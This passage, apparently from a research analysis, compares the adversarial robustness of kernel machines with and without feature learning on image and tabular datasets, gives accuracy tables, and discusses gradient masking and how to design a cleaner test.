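| 1/255 | 58.2 | 71.1 |
| 2/255 | 53.9 | 56.6 |
| 4/255 | 46.0 | 36.1 |
| 8/255 | 34.4 | 21.3 |
| 20/255 | 21.3 | 9.8 |

Feature learning raised accuracy on unchanged images by 20 points, and the machine remained more accurate than the base kernel under attack up to a budget of about 2.4/255. At larger budgets, the base kernel was more accurate. Of the images each model classified correctly before the attack, the base kernel still classified 86% correctly at 2/255 and 55% at 8/255, compared with 69% and 26% after feature learning. Feature learning therefore improved robust accuracy at small budgets by raising initial accuracy, although it made correct predictions easier to overturn.

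The size of that loss is uncertain. A length scale of 0.05 was the smallest in the search, and narrow Gaussian kernels are prone to gradient masking. The base kernel still had 13.6% accuracy at 55/255, possibly because the attack stalled. If it did, some of the apparent loss from feature learning comes from overestimating the base kernel's robustness. The gradient-free checks covered only the greyscale datasets.

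Tabular data gave mixed results as well. These accuracies, in per cent, are for a budget of 0.03 after the attack's repair step:

| Dataset | Ridge regression, unchanged | Feature machine, unchanged | Ridge regression, attacked | Feature machine, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phishing | 92.6 | 95.2 | 36.8 | 56.4 |
| Bank Marketing | 89.7 | 89.7 | 85.6 | 66.2 |
| Adult | 72.4 | 80.8 | 45.4 | 33.7 |

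Feature learning raised robust accuracy by 20 points on Phishing and lowered it by 19 on Bank Marketing, where both models had the same accuracy on unchanged records. On Adult, it improved accuracy on unchanged records but reduced robust accuracy. As in the earlier comparison on tabular data, the two models may have been tested on different records.

Yadav and colleagues tuned each kind of machine for accuracy on unchanged data, so the two may also differ in length scale and ridge penalty, except in the SVHN table. A cleaner test would fix both settings, add one round at a time, and compare distances to the boundary only for inputs that every version classifies correctly. For the Gaussian kernel, one could also compute the RKHS-norm certificate, adjusted for the stretching by M, to check that changes in the measured distances don't come from the attack.
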